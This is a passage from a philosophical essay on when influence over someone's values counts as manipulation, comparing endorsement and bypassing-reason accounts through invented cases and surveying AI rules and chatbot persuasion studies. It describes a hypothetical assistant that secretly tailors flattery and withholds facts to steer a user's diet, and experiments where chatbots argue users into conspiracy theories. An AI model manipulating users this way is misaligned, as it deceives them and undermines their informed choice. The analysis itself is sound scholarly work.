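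The comparison works because the sum has a right answer, and checking it carefully makes her more likely to find it. Her confidence alone would count for very little. The philosopher Adrian Piper similarly objects that nobody can simply decide that no questions remain, because anything unresolved or suspicious keeps raising them, however decisive a person feels. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she says that a stopping point with real authority needs a better reason than being too tired or unwilling to continue.

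A competent brainwasher would also aim for wholeheartedness. Beth has no reservations about hard work and sees no reason to deliberate further, while Dora, who sometimes trusts cool argument and sometimes strong feeling, may never be wholehearted about anything. That difference is no reason to trust Beth's endorsement more. Some critics also think the ideal misdescribes people who have inherited conflicting traditions, for whom ambivalence may be an honest response. Quante defends Frankfurt by saying that Frankfurt used such strong language to answer the regress, not to describe how people ordinarily run their lives. Frankfurt later appealed to being satisfied with one's desires, but Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that this also fails because satisfaction still depends on the person's attitudes towards those desires.

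A less demanding answer is that Ana's reflection counts unless there is some reason to doubt it, so she doesn't need to approve of it, or to approve of approving of it. This fits how people live. Christman says that the autonomy a liberal state relies on shouldn't require more reflection than its citizens are able or willing to do. Quante, whose default-and-challenge model is a version of the same idea, admits that nobody can list every possible challenge in advance. He thinks that treating people as autonomous ultimately rests on trust, and that this is no reason for general scepticism.

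But a missing objection has causes too, and the psychologists are the reason Beth doesn't object. If only she may raise a challenge, nobody will. If other people may raise one, they can point to the invoices. The invoices seem like an excellent reason for doubt, but because of what they show about the dean's methods, not because of anything Beth endorses. The presumption works like the presumption of innocence, which guides a court when nobody has produced any evidence but doesn't make the defendant innocent.

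Other philosophers reject the hierarchy and let a person's attitudes support one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such proposals. Marilyn Friedman objects to assuming an uncaused "true self" at the top of a pyramid of desires, and suggests integrating desires of different orders with one another instead. Laura Ekstrom holds that the beliefs and preferences that make up the true self get their authority from fitting together. Ana's trust in argument fits with her memory of the group as fair, which fits with her respect for the farmer who disagreed with her. She could question any of these while relying on the rest, much as Watson says people do, and none of them has to come first.

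This seems to me the best description of how people reflect, but an influence can be illegitimate even if the resulting attitudes fit together. Brainwashing made Beth far more coherent than she was when she had long lunches, a half-finished book and presumably some guilt about both. The hungry wife's attitudes also fit together perfectly. Adding Noggle's condition that new attitudes must grow out of old ones would exclude Beth's brainwashing, but it would still allow a manipulator to work on one small tension at a time.

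A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay similarly suggests that idealization should go in small steps, each of which ratifies the next. The commenter expects this to help with the most obvious and urgent problems but then quickly become less useful, and adds that even the simple early steps involve value judgements. That sounds right. Dora can easily approve of getting some sleep before she decides about the retreat, but it is harder for her to approve of a decision about how much weight to give to grief.

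The remaining hope is that further checking eventually stops making a difference. Perhaps a hundred copies of Carlsmith would agree with ten, and a billion years of thought would reach the same conclusions as a thousand. He takes this possibility seriously but notes that someone still has to choose which kind of checking to continue, so many different kinds would have to lead to roughly the same conclusions. Even partial agreement would be useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can safely rule that out even if they disagree about the rest. Similarly, he points out that some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald man may have.

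However, agreement can have a bad cause. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All the checks would then give the same result, and adding more would not expose the problem.

### Vetting a retreat

In an invented example, a town council wants to vet retreats like the one Dora considered before lending them the town hall. The council counts a retreat as bad if it works by exhausting people until they can't think clearly. It sends residents to attend separately, tells them truthfully how the retreat works, and approves it only if they all endorse its methods. Each resident endorses a bad retreat 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that three residents all endorse it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

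Now suppose that one bad retreat in ten is so effective that it wins over everybody who attends. These retreats always pass, and the other nine in ten pass as before. With n residents, the chance that a bad retreat is approved is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Residents who attend | All mistakes independent | One bad retreat in ten wins over everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
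| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

The last column never falls below 10 per cent, however many visitors the council sends. After three visits, about 93 per cent of the bad retreats that pass are ones that win over every visitor, and a fourth visitor would hardly ever catch one of those.

The council would do better to ask someone who stays at home, reads the timetable and talks to people before and after they go. She misses some of what it is like to be there, so suppose she overlooks 40 per cent of bad retreats, while a single resident who attends overlooks 28 per cent. If the retreat can't influence her and her mistakes are unrelated to the others', adding her to the three visitors cuts the chance of approving a bad retreat from 10.7 per cent to 4.3, which is lower than any number of extra visitors could bring it.

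Checks can also block fair retreats. If each visitor mistakenly rejects a fair retreat 10 per cent of the time, three visitors will turn away 27 per cent of fair retreats, and ten will turn away 65 per cent. So the council has a better reason than fatigue to stop adding checks. It can stop when another check would probably do more harm, by costing money or blocking fair retreats, than it would prevent. That is reasonable as long as some of the checking is beyond the retreat's influence and the council can withdraw the hall if it finds it was wrong. The council won't know the true figures, and should worry more about the 10 per cent if the changes the retreat makes are hard to undo.

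Someone who thinks that endorsement is what makes a process legitimate can't use this reasoning. The figures are based on the assumption that a retreat can be bad even though everyone who checks it approves, just as a sum can be wrong after three people have checked it. If approval made the retreat legitimate, a retreat that everyone approved couldn't be bad. A defender could say that a bad retreat is one that ideal checkers would reject, and that the residents are more or less reliable guides to what those checkers would say. That makes sense of the error rates, but the defender must then explain what makes the checkers ideal. If they are ideal because still better checkers would endorse them, the regress starts again. If they are ideal because they are rested, informed and free of the leader's influence, then legitimacy depends on those facts, which would matter whether or not anyone endorsed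 them.

Carlsmith gives up looking for a final judge. He thinks a person eventually has to make some choices that create her standards, instead of trying to match what a hypothetical self would say, though he admits he hasn't worked out what separates such a choice from an arbitrary one. Dora might reasonably decide in this way to be someone who trusts seminars. But Beth could decide just as firmly to be someone who lives for her work, using the values that the dean paid for. Her decision may settle how she should live from now on, but not whether the dean was entitled to have her brainwashed.

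## Is manipulation better defined as bypassing a person's reason?

There may be a simpler explanation of what the dean did wrong. His psychologists changed Beth's values without giving her any reason to change them. On a bypassing account, this is manipulation because of how the influence worked, whether or not Beth approves of it at any stage. A process therefore can't pass the test by producing its own approval. There is also no regress, because whether the psychologists gave Beth any reasons is a matter of fact.

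Many philosophers accept some version of this definition. Gorin, who argues against it, thinks it is the dominant view of manipulation if any view is. But its supporters mean different things by "bypassing", and the verdicts on Ben and Cara depend on which meaning they choose.

### Four versions of bypassing

In the literal sense, an influence bypasses a person's reason if it changes what she does or wants without any deliberation on her part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal message to drink Coke, which would qualify if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Beth's brainwashing and Cara's hypnosis both fit this description. Ben's chats mostly don't, because he thought about what the assistant told him.

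Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This reverses both verdicts. The assistant manipulated Ben, because he couldn't easily have found out how it chose its messages, but the hypnotist didn't manipulate Cara, because she knew exactly what he was doing. Alan Strudler suggests a narrower condition, that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know about it. Ben's assistant would then have manipulated him with some messages and not others. The flattery would probably have failed if he had known its purpose, but the fact about slaughterhouses might have moved him anyway.

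According to Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one reading, the manipulator adds something non-rational to the person's thinking. The person may deliberate for as long as she likes, but flattery or fear partly replaces the reasons that should guide her.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An effort to influence someone's choice is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" her capacity for reflection and deliberation. He includes "sufficiently" because, without it, a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice might count as a manipulator. Suppose officials warn people that skipping some precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease,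 when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call it mildly manipulative, because the officials chose the more frightening of two accurate descriptions. He adds that the warning might still be justified if it saved enough lives.

Sunstein's standard is objective, because it depends on whether the influence engaged the person's deliberation enough, not on whether she believes it did. So the assistant may have manipulated Ben even though he is confident that he thought the matter through. But Sunstein also says that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards, when people ask why nobody let them decide for themselves. This is close to disapproving of a process after the fact, although he treats it as a common sign of manipulation and not as what makes something manipulative.

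### Too strict or too loose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in March 2026, raises a dilemma for the bypassing account. If we take "bypassing" strictly, the account misses much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. In one of Sunstein's examples, a father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote town in Nebraska. He mentions the years he spent raising the child, which weren't always fun, and wonders aloud how much longer he will live. The child may think about this for days, so the guilt trip hardly bypasses deliberation, and it isn't hidden either.

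Nagging raises the same problem. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening makes no secret of the method or the aim. Gregory Whitfield tries to save a version of the hidden-influence view by requiring only that manipulators can plausibly deny their intentions, but nagging doesn't seem to depend on deniability, since everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants.

If we broaden the account to cover every non-rational influence, it condemns far too much. Graphic pictures of car crashes may tell drivers nothing new about texting at the wheel, but they don't seem manipulative. Appealing to the Golden Rule doesn't seem manipulative either, though it asks people to imagine how an action would feel to the person affected, and often works more through feeling than through facts. The same is true of dressing up for an interview, even though one smart outfit is poor evidence of what someone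 is usually like.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, traces the problem to language. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sarcastic remark, and the listener tells which is meant from the speaker's tone and manner. Tone and manner aren't arguments, but if every such cue bypassed reason, the definition would count nearly all conversation as manipulation.

One response is to count fitting emotions as part of reason. Horror may be a reasonable response to what happens in a slaughterhouse, in which case the campaigner in Ana's group can show photographs without manipulating anyone. This is sensible, but we still need a way to tell which emotional appeals are fitting, and the bypassing definition was supposed to provide one. Sunstein's "sufficiently" avoids both halves of the dilemma by not fixing a threshold. Cohen objects that how much reflection is sufficient then depends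 on prevailing conventions. That is probably acceptable for a regulator, but it is less satisfactory as an explanation of why Ben has a complaint, especially if secretly tailored messages become so common that they are conventionally accepted.

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, considers why wearing cologne on a date seems harmless, although the wearer presumably hopes to be attractive without giving any reasons. His two explanations are that the wearer uses no special knowledge of the other person's mind, and that both people know, or should know, the rules of dating. Ben's assistant differs on both points, because it picks messages for their predicted effect on him in particular, and he doesn't know this. The appeal to known rules goes part of the way towards process endorsement, since someone who accepts a date accepts that the other person may try to charm her. But knowing about a practice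 is weaker than approving of it, because many people know how casinos work and still think they treat gamblers unfairly.

### Gorin's cases

Gorin argues that no definition of manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason can be right, because people can manipulate one another using only good reasons. He improves the definition step by step and finds a counterexample to each new version.

Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning. When a candidate who doubts that God exists quotes scripture to win religious voters, the trick works only if they infer that he is like them. Manipulation might instead be defined as interfering with reason by causing mental states that stop it from working properly, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. Gorin's Dr Rasmussin is a counterexample to this definition. His ninety-year-old patient wants an expensive treatment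 that he thinks futile and has already decided not to provide. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, which leads her to "refuse". She would have gone on demanding the treatment if he had said that 90 per cent survive, so he got his result by using a bias he hadn't created.

We could say instead that a manipulator stops someone's reason from serving its function, which is to help her get what she wants. That accounts for Dr Rasmussin's case, since his patient wants above all to live longer. In Gorin's next case, Jacques believes in God, but also believes that life without God would be meaningless and that he would have no reason to continue a meaningless life. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and shows them to him. Jacques reflects on them calmly, accepts them and kills himself.

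Gorin doesn't say whether James believes the arguments, so suppose he does. Then James tells no lies, hides no evidence and exploits no bias. Jacques reasons well from what he already believes, which is what this definition takes reason to be for. Yet it would be very strange to say that James merely persuaded him.

A defender can reply that the job of reason is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. Gorin answers with the example of Green, a politician who cares only about global warming. She knows she would lose if she campaigned on it, so she adopts popular policies on everything else and argues for them persuasively. She wins, then pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Even if her popular policies were the right ones, so that people who voted for her because of them had good reason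 to do so, she still seems to have manipulated them.

Green's case is less convincing than Jacques's. Her voters were choosing a president, and she kept quiet about how much of her effort would go into policies they disliked. A defender of the bypassing account could say that she didn't engage their reason on the point that mattered most. Another of Gorin's cases avoids this weakness. A man gives a friend two months of honest, sensible advice so that she will believe an enormous lie he plans to tell her later, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it. She has relied only on good advice, but if she read about his plan in his journal, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her all along.

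In these cases, people would feel used if they learned why the other person was helping or persuading them. Jacques could be appalled that his cousin James had brought him the arguments and still think them sound, since James's greed has no bearing on whether God exists. Ben could likewise keep his view of meat and be furious about the assistant. Process endorsement explains these reactions more easily than bypassing does, because a truthful description of the process can include the influencer's purpose.

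### Making people respond worse to reasons

Some philosophers think manipulation works against a person's reason without necessarily bypassing it. Jason Hanna says that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that in fact make a person's deliberation worse. By this definition, the pictures of car crashes aren't manipulative, because they probably make drivers think more sensibly about texting. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. In his view, manipulators exploit people's ability to reason and turn it against them. On this account, the assistant could have manipulated Ben even if eating animals is wrong, by using flattery to lead him to the right conclusion.

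Gorin's own later proposal is that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. As Cohen quotes the full definition, A manipulates B into doing something if A influences B deliberately and without coercion, and one of four conditions holds:

1. A believes that B doesn't have sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B does have sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act for some other reason.
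4. A uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons.

James meets the first or the second condition, depending on whether he thinks Jacques has good reason to die. Dr Rasmussin and Cara's hypnotist both meet the fourth. Cohen points out that anyone who gives a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder meets it too.

Cohen also thinks the definition can't be applied without some prior sense of what manipulation is. In his example, David tells Dina that she would make useful contacts at a party. The advice is true and good, but David hopes Dina will bring a friend he fancies. His hope would seem harmless if Dina had asked him whether to go, but the same advice would look manipulative if he had approached her, knowing that she was interested in him. The definition's four conditions don't mention who started the conversation.

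The encyclopedia raises another question for all accounts of this kind: which reasons do manipulators stop people from following? If they are the reasons that actually exist, we may need to know whether eating meat is wrong before we can say whether the assistant made Ben worse at responding to them. People who disagree about meat would then disagree about the assistant too, which the test was meant to prevent. If they are the reasons Ben would recognise given his own beliefs and values, the test stays neutral, but James's case is still a problem because he helped Jacques follow exactly such reasons.

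Robert Noggle's account offers a way around this. On his view, manipulating someone means trying to lead them into a mistake, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, or too much attention to something unimportant. Philosophers call this a trickery account, and it treats deception as the special case where the mistake is a false belief. In his 1996 version, the influencer's own standards determine what counts as a mistake. We can then ask whether the influencer was trying to produce a state of mind that he himself regarded as faulty, without settling the ethics of meat. But Gorin notes that this leaves out manipulators who mean well. If the people behind Ben's assistant sincerely think that everyone should be horrified by meat, then by their own standards they weren't leading him into a mistake.

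Noggle's more recent work also covers pressure. The parent who gives in to nagging and buys the phone may still think it a bad idea. If so, she has acted against her own better judgement, which Noggle also counts as a mistake. This neatly brings nagging and deception under one account. But manipulative pressure may not always work this way, because a parent might sensibly decide that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

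Cohen offers a counterexample to Noggle's account. A beggar follows a generous family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for money. The father gives because he feels awkward about buying luxuries in front of a poor man and wants to set his children a good example. He has acted on his own values and made no obvious mistake, yet the beggar has cleverly manoeuvred him. Some people will think this is skilful asking rather than manipulation, and if they are right, the case is not a counterexample.

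Noggle and Cohen's disagreement about therapy bears directly on Cara's case. Noggle says that a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit her own view of what she has reason to want is practising therapy, not manipulating her. Cohen replies that therapy can also be manipulative. He describes a psychoanalyst who covertly encourages a patient to fall in love with him to help uncover what she is hiding. Cohen considers this plainly manipulative, even if it does her good.

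By Noggle's test, Cara's hypnotist didn't manipulate her, since she already thought she would be better off without her taste for cigarettes. But the brother who hypnotised her in her sleep also seems to pass the test, because he gave her exactly the same tastes. Unlike an account based only on whether her desires now match her judgement, process endorsement can use the fact that she agreed to the hypnotist's treatment but not the brother's.

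All these accounts assume that the influencer acts intentionally, which is awkward when the influencer is a machine. Michael Klenk avoids part of the problem by defining manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator disregards whether a method shows people reasons for what he wants them to think or do. Ben's assistant fits this definition well. It selects messages by their predicted effect, regardless of whether they give him a good reason, so a fact and a compliment are interchangeable if they work equally well.

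After reviewing such proposals, Cohen suspects that no definition will capture manipulation. That is a problem for anyone who hoped bypassing would provide a clear test. But process endorsement has a similar weakness, because someone has to judge which facts about an influence are relevant enough to include in its description.

### The two criteria compared

Ben's assistant mixes facts with flattery, so his case isn't a clean test of the two criteria. A better test would use a more scrupulous assistant that gives him only true facts and sound arguments. Its makers sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong, and they have set it to leave out some true facts that would make Ben hesitate, because they consider those facts misleading.

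Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defines rational manipulation as arguing for a view one sincerely holds and thinks justified, while deliberately withholding true information because the other person might take it as evidence for the opposite view. His example is a supporter of abortion rights who avoids mentioning certain facts about fetal development. Leaving things out for lack of time or concentrating on the strongest points doesn't count.

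Breakey adds that the other person must have no compelling reason to expect the omission. Everyone in Ana's discussion group knows that the campaigner is there to argue for animals and the farmer for farming, so neither of them has to make the other's case. Ben thinks he is talking to an assistant, so he has no such reason to expect omissions. According to Breakey, rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the other person understands it and consents. This is close to asking whether Ben would endorse the process once someone had truthfully described it to him.

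The table sorts some cases by both criteria, using before-the-fact endorsement and the strict sense of bypassing:

| | Would approve beforehand | Would refuse beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason | Cara and her hypnotist; the hungry wife and the pill that removes her resentment | Beth and the dean's psychologists |
| Engages reason | Ana and her discussion group | Ben and the scrupulous assistant; the second Ana, who argues about animals at dinner |

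The two criteria agree about Ana's group and Beth's brainwashing. In each of the other two boxes, one case favours process endorsement and the other favours the bypassing account. Cara's hypnosis seems acceptable, but the hungry wife's approval of the pill is less reassuring because an unjust upbringing shaped the values behind it. Ben has a fair complaint about the scrupulous assistant, but the second Ana has none about a dinner guest who argued with her openly.

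### Rivals, conditions and permissions

If the two criteria are rivals, the table doesn't show that either is better. But they may answer different questions. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, thinks we can define manipulation first and decide afterwards when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient for the sake of her health. On that approach, we could use a bypassing account to identify manipulative influences, and endorsement to help decide which of them are legitimate. This requires using "manipulation" in a neutral sense, but anyone who reserves the word for illegitimate influence can instead distinguish bypassing from wrongful bypassing.

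The bypassing account could also supply a condition on valid endorsement, namely that the person reaches it by reasoning. Cara's approval would count because she thought about her habit and the treatment, even though the treatment itself involved no thinking. The condition excludes a process that ends by making people approve of it, since that last step gives them no reasons. It also stops the regress, because Cara's reasoning doesn't need anyone's endorsement to count as reasoning.

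Beth's approval is harder to exclude, because the dean had finished bypassing her reason before she reasoned her way to thanking him. The condition therefore has to cover the source of the values she reasoned from as well as the reasoning itself. But it can't require that all of a person's values came from reason, because everyone has some from early childhood that didn't. A workable version would discount Beth's approval because the dean's process implanted the values behind it by bypassing her reason, but it would not discount values she had before he interfered.

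Defining manipulation as bypassing reason faces the same dilemma about strict and loose readings. Suppose Cara's family had nagged her for months until she agreed to see the hypnotist. On a strict reading, nobody bypassed her reason, so her agreement would be valid, but on the loosest reading, even a worried look from her daughter would invalidate it. Noggle's test works better than either reading. Cara's agreement shouldn't count if she gave in while still thinking the treatment was a bad idea, but it should if the worried look made her notice how much she was frightening her daughter.

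The remaining possibility is that endorsement gives other people permission to bypass someone's reason. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife that he is trying to quit and that she may use any technique she likes, including manipulation. Sunstein thinks such consent justifies manipulation, but that transparency doesn't. Ben's case makes this plausible, because the company could announce on its website that the assistant steers people towards vegetarianism, and Ben still wouldn't have agreed to it.

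Permission also helps explain a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people will think that he did the right thing overall, but that it would have been better to help her without manipulation. That reservation would be much weaker if she had asked him beforehand to do whatever it took. Her decision to leave gave him a reason to help, but only her request would have given him permission to manipulate her.

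Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation. Falling in love, for instance, often involves a lot of it, and few people would want courtship without any charm or calculated mystery. Her critics can answer that the kinds people would accept aren't the wrongful kinds, but they would then in effect be conceding that acceptance helps determine which kinds are wrongful.

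The limits of a permission again depend on the description. The alcoholic who says that manipulation is "on the table" hasn't allowed his wife to turn him against his brother, even if the brother drinks. A broader permission leaves more room for things he never considered. A hypnotist who offers to remove one taste, and warns that the change may last, asks for permission that is much easier to judge.

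The conditional and permissive views can be combined. Open argument would need no advance permission, although people could still ask for it to stop. Influence that bypasses someone's reason would need her approval beforehand, obtained without bypassing her reason. The combined view allows the dinner conversation and Cara's hypnosis, but not what the dean did. To protect Ben from the scrupulous assistant, it must also require permission for arguing while secretly withholding evidence, as Breakey's view suggests. It doesn't settle the hungry wife's case, because it is unclear whether her upbringing bypassed her reason or gave her bad reasons that she accepted.

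Combining the criteria reduces the role of endorsement. The original proposal required a person's approval for every influence on her values. On the combined view, her approval matters mainly when an influence has already failed another test. The combined view is somewhat less simple, but it has the large advantage that Ana's friends don't need her permission to disagree with her.

### Definitions in rules for AI

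Rules for AI systems rely mostly on the idea of bypassing reason, but they also refer to consent and disclosure. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from exploiting people's psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This matches the broader view of reason, on which a fitting emotion is a proper response to the facts. The constitution also treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This resembles Breakey's sunlight test, which Ben's assistant would fail because of its secrecy, even if its messages contained no flattery.

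Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the narrower purpose of deciding which AI systems to ban. It covers those that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the Act's preamble, a technique can be manipulative even if people are aware of it, provided they can't resist it, so the law doesn't adopt a pure hidden-influence account. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which they associate with transparency and respect for a person's autonomy.

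The preamble also allows for something like Cara's treatment. It says the ban shouldn't affect medical practices such as psychological treatment if practitioners follow the law and medical standards, for instance by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. This comes close to treating endorsement as permission to bypass a person's reason. Article 5 probably wouldn't help Ben much. The assistant may well have impaired his ability to make an informed decision, but it would be hard to show that becoming a vegetarian had caused him significant harm.

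## What tests could show that a process is endorsed?

A therapist can get a patient's explicit consent by asking for it, but asking is a less reliable test of endorsement, because a process that has already changed someone may also have taught her to say she approves. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several better questions. Some are put to the person influenced, some to the influencer or to strangers, and some can be answered from the facts about how the influence works.

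### Disclosure

An obvious test is to explain the influence truthfully to the person and see whether it still works, or whether the person still approves of it. The criterion depends on approval. If Ben keeps his view of meat but is furious about the assistant's influence, the influence passes the first version of the test but doesn't meet the criterion.

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea, who write about manipulation in politics and public policy, have worked out a careful version of the test. They start with the influencer. On their account, influence that openly gives someone reasons is free of manipulation if and only if it meets two conditions:

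1. Suitable Reasons: the influencer regards the reasons she offers as reasons for the claim she is making, even if she has other reasons to reject it.
2. Testimonial Honesty: she intends to give relevant and truthful information, and doesn't intend to hide anything that bears on her aims.

The reasons don't have to be good ones. Someone who trusts vaccines because none of her vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19 can pass this reason on without manipulating anybody. People also don't have to act on the reasons they give, so a teetotaller can honestly recommend a small brewery's beer over a large one's. But James, who argued his cousin Jacques out of believing in God so that Jacques would kill himself and James would get his money, fails the test. Even if he thinks his arguments show that God doesn't exist, he doesn't think they are a reason for suicide. This is an advantage over the bypassing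 accounts, which had trouble explaining what James did wrong.

Ben's assistant fails both conditions. Its makers wouldn't regard a compliment as a reason to stop eating meat, and they hide how it picks its messages. The scrupulous assistant, which uses only true facts and sound arguments, meets the first condition. Its makers might defend leaving out facts they consider misleading, since Dowding and Oprea don't expect anyone to disclose everything and suggest asking what you would want to know to make an informed decision. But the makers still fail the honesty condition, because they hide from Ben that the assistant is trying to change his mind.

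Much influence gives people no reasons. For example, a cafeteria puts salads at eye level, or a road planner has trees planted closer together before a sharp bend so that drivers slow down. Dowding and Oprea count such influence as at least mildly manipulative unless someone discloses it or its purpose is already clear. To judge how manipulative it is, they imagine what the influencer would say if she disclosed it honestly. The cafeteria's manager would say that people tend to pick what is at eye level and that she wants them to eat well. A supermarket manager might have to admit that he sells the eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. They then consider how embarrassed the influencer would be to say this, and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it.

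The influencer's embarrassment is a poor test of manipulation, because some governments comfortably defend very manipulative policies, while a shy man might be mortified to explain that he invited a lonely neighbour to dinner to cheer her up. The target's reaction is much closer to process endorsement under a truthful description. But Dowding and Oprea expect people to feel manipulated if they disagree with the reasons behind the influence and not if they agree. If they are right, the target's answer may mostly show whether she shares the influencer's aims.

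An experiment with chatbots shows how disclosure can affect an influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the first of four studies, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In the fourth study, participants whom a chatbot had argued out of a theory also received corrections, but the effect on their beliefs remained.

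So the honest influence lasted better after disclosure than the dishonest influence did. Participants learned about the deception and heard the correct facts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the reversal. It also measured what people believed about the conspiracy, not whether they approved of how the chatbot had treated them.

A disclosure test doesn't catch sincere influencers. Suppose the leader of Dora's retreat believes exhaustion clears the mind, tells everyone so in advance and goes without sleep himself. He meets both of Dowding and Oprea's conditions and has nothing to be embarrassed about, but his guests may still be too tired to think. The test also classes the trees by the road as at least mildly manipulative, though most drivers would be glad of them. Dowding and Oprea accept this because they think mild manipulation is often justified.

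### Content independence

Under another test, which doesn't require anyone's approval, persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message was. Carlsmith discusses this rule in *On the limits of idealized values*, using the examples of a fiery orator who can convince people of anything and a pattern of pixels with the same power. An experimenter could check a real method of persuasion by running it again with the opposite message.

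The test is whether an organiser could have chosen the outcome and reached it by the same means. An organiser who wanted Ana's discussion group to produce meat-eaters would probably have had to silence the campaigner, which would have made it a different kind of group. The makers of Ben's assistant could probably have used it to make him eat more meat just by changing its goal. This test is easy to confuse with whether a process could have turned out differently. Ana's group might have left her a meat-eater, but that doesn't count against it, because the outcome depended on what she made of the arguments.

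Real chatbots can persuade people in either direction, as the one that Teng and colleagues tested did with moral judgements. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, about as much as arguing for it raised belief. In a later study, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.6. This was partly because the chatbot sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, but it was also less persuasive when it did promote the theory. Content independence is therefore a matter of degree, and restricting a chatbot to truthful arguments seems to reduce it.

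The same results show a weakness in the test. The method the chatbot used to talk people out of conspiracy theories worked equally well for talking them into one. If that counts against the chatbot, an influence can fail the test because of what someone else could have done with the same method. A gifted teacher could probably convince a class of something false, but that doesn't make her lessons on photosynthesis objectionable.

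Carlsmith's own counterexample is people's harmless attachment to whatever home town they have, and he adds that evolution could have produced creatures with wildly different values. Limiting the test to deliberate influence would exclude cases where nobody chose the home town to shape what a child will love. But some parents do move to the countryside so that their children will grow up loving it, and this seems harmless too.

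A pass shows only that the content of the message mattered. Carlsmith's egoist novel passes, for instance, but it might enlighten people or brainwash them. Even a lie can pass, because a false report that someone's child is in danger will make her drop everything, while a report about the weather wouldn't.

Cara's treatment fails the test of content independence, because the hypnotist could as easily have put her off carrots. She doesn't mind, since she was paying for that power. To turn content independence into a test of endorsement, someone would have to tell the person that the method would have worked for any conclusion, then ask whether she still approves. Cara would say yes, but Ben might well say no.

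### Course correction

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, a change's legitimacy depends largely on how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and he could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She finds Finley's case ambiguous because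 nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system is designed to make a company money and may encourage compulsive viewing. She presents this analysis as a starting point and wants to test it on cases from parenting and education.

The simplest way to apply the test is to ask people whether they could have stopped, but giving them the chance to stop would be more informative. The video company could pause the jazz recommendations for a fortnight and then ask Finley whether to turn them back on. A yes after the break would be better evidence of approval than another fortnight of watching.

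Ana can miss a meeting, argue back or suggest a different speaker. Ben can also stop in one sense, because he can close the app at any time. But he can't redirect a change he doesn't know is happening, and he has no reason to close an app that seems to be a neutral assistant. His assistant fails the test only if control requires knowing what there is to control, so the test depends on disclosure.

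It also misses influence that leaves people free to quit but removes their wish to, like the machine whose users come to think bliss is the highest good. And passing the test doesn't show approval, because people can stay out of politeness, as they do in meetings they dislike.

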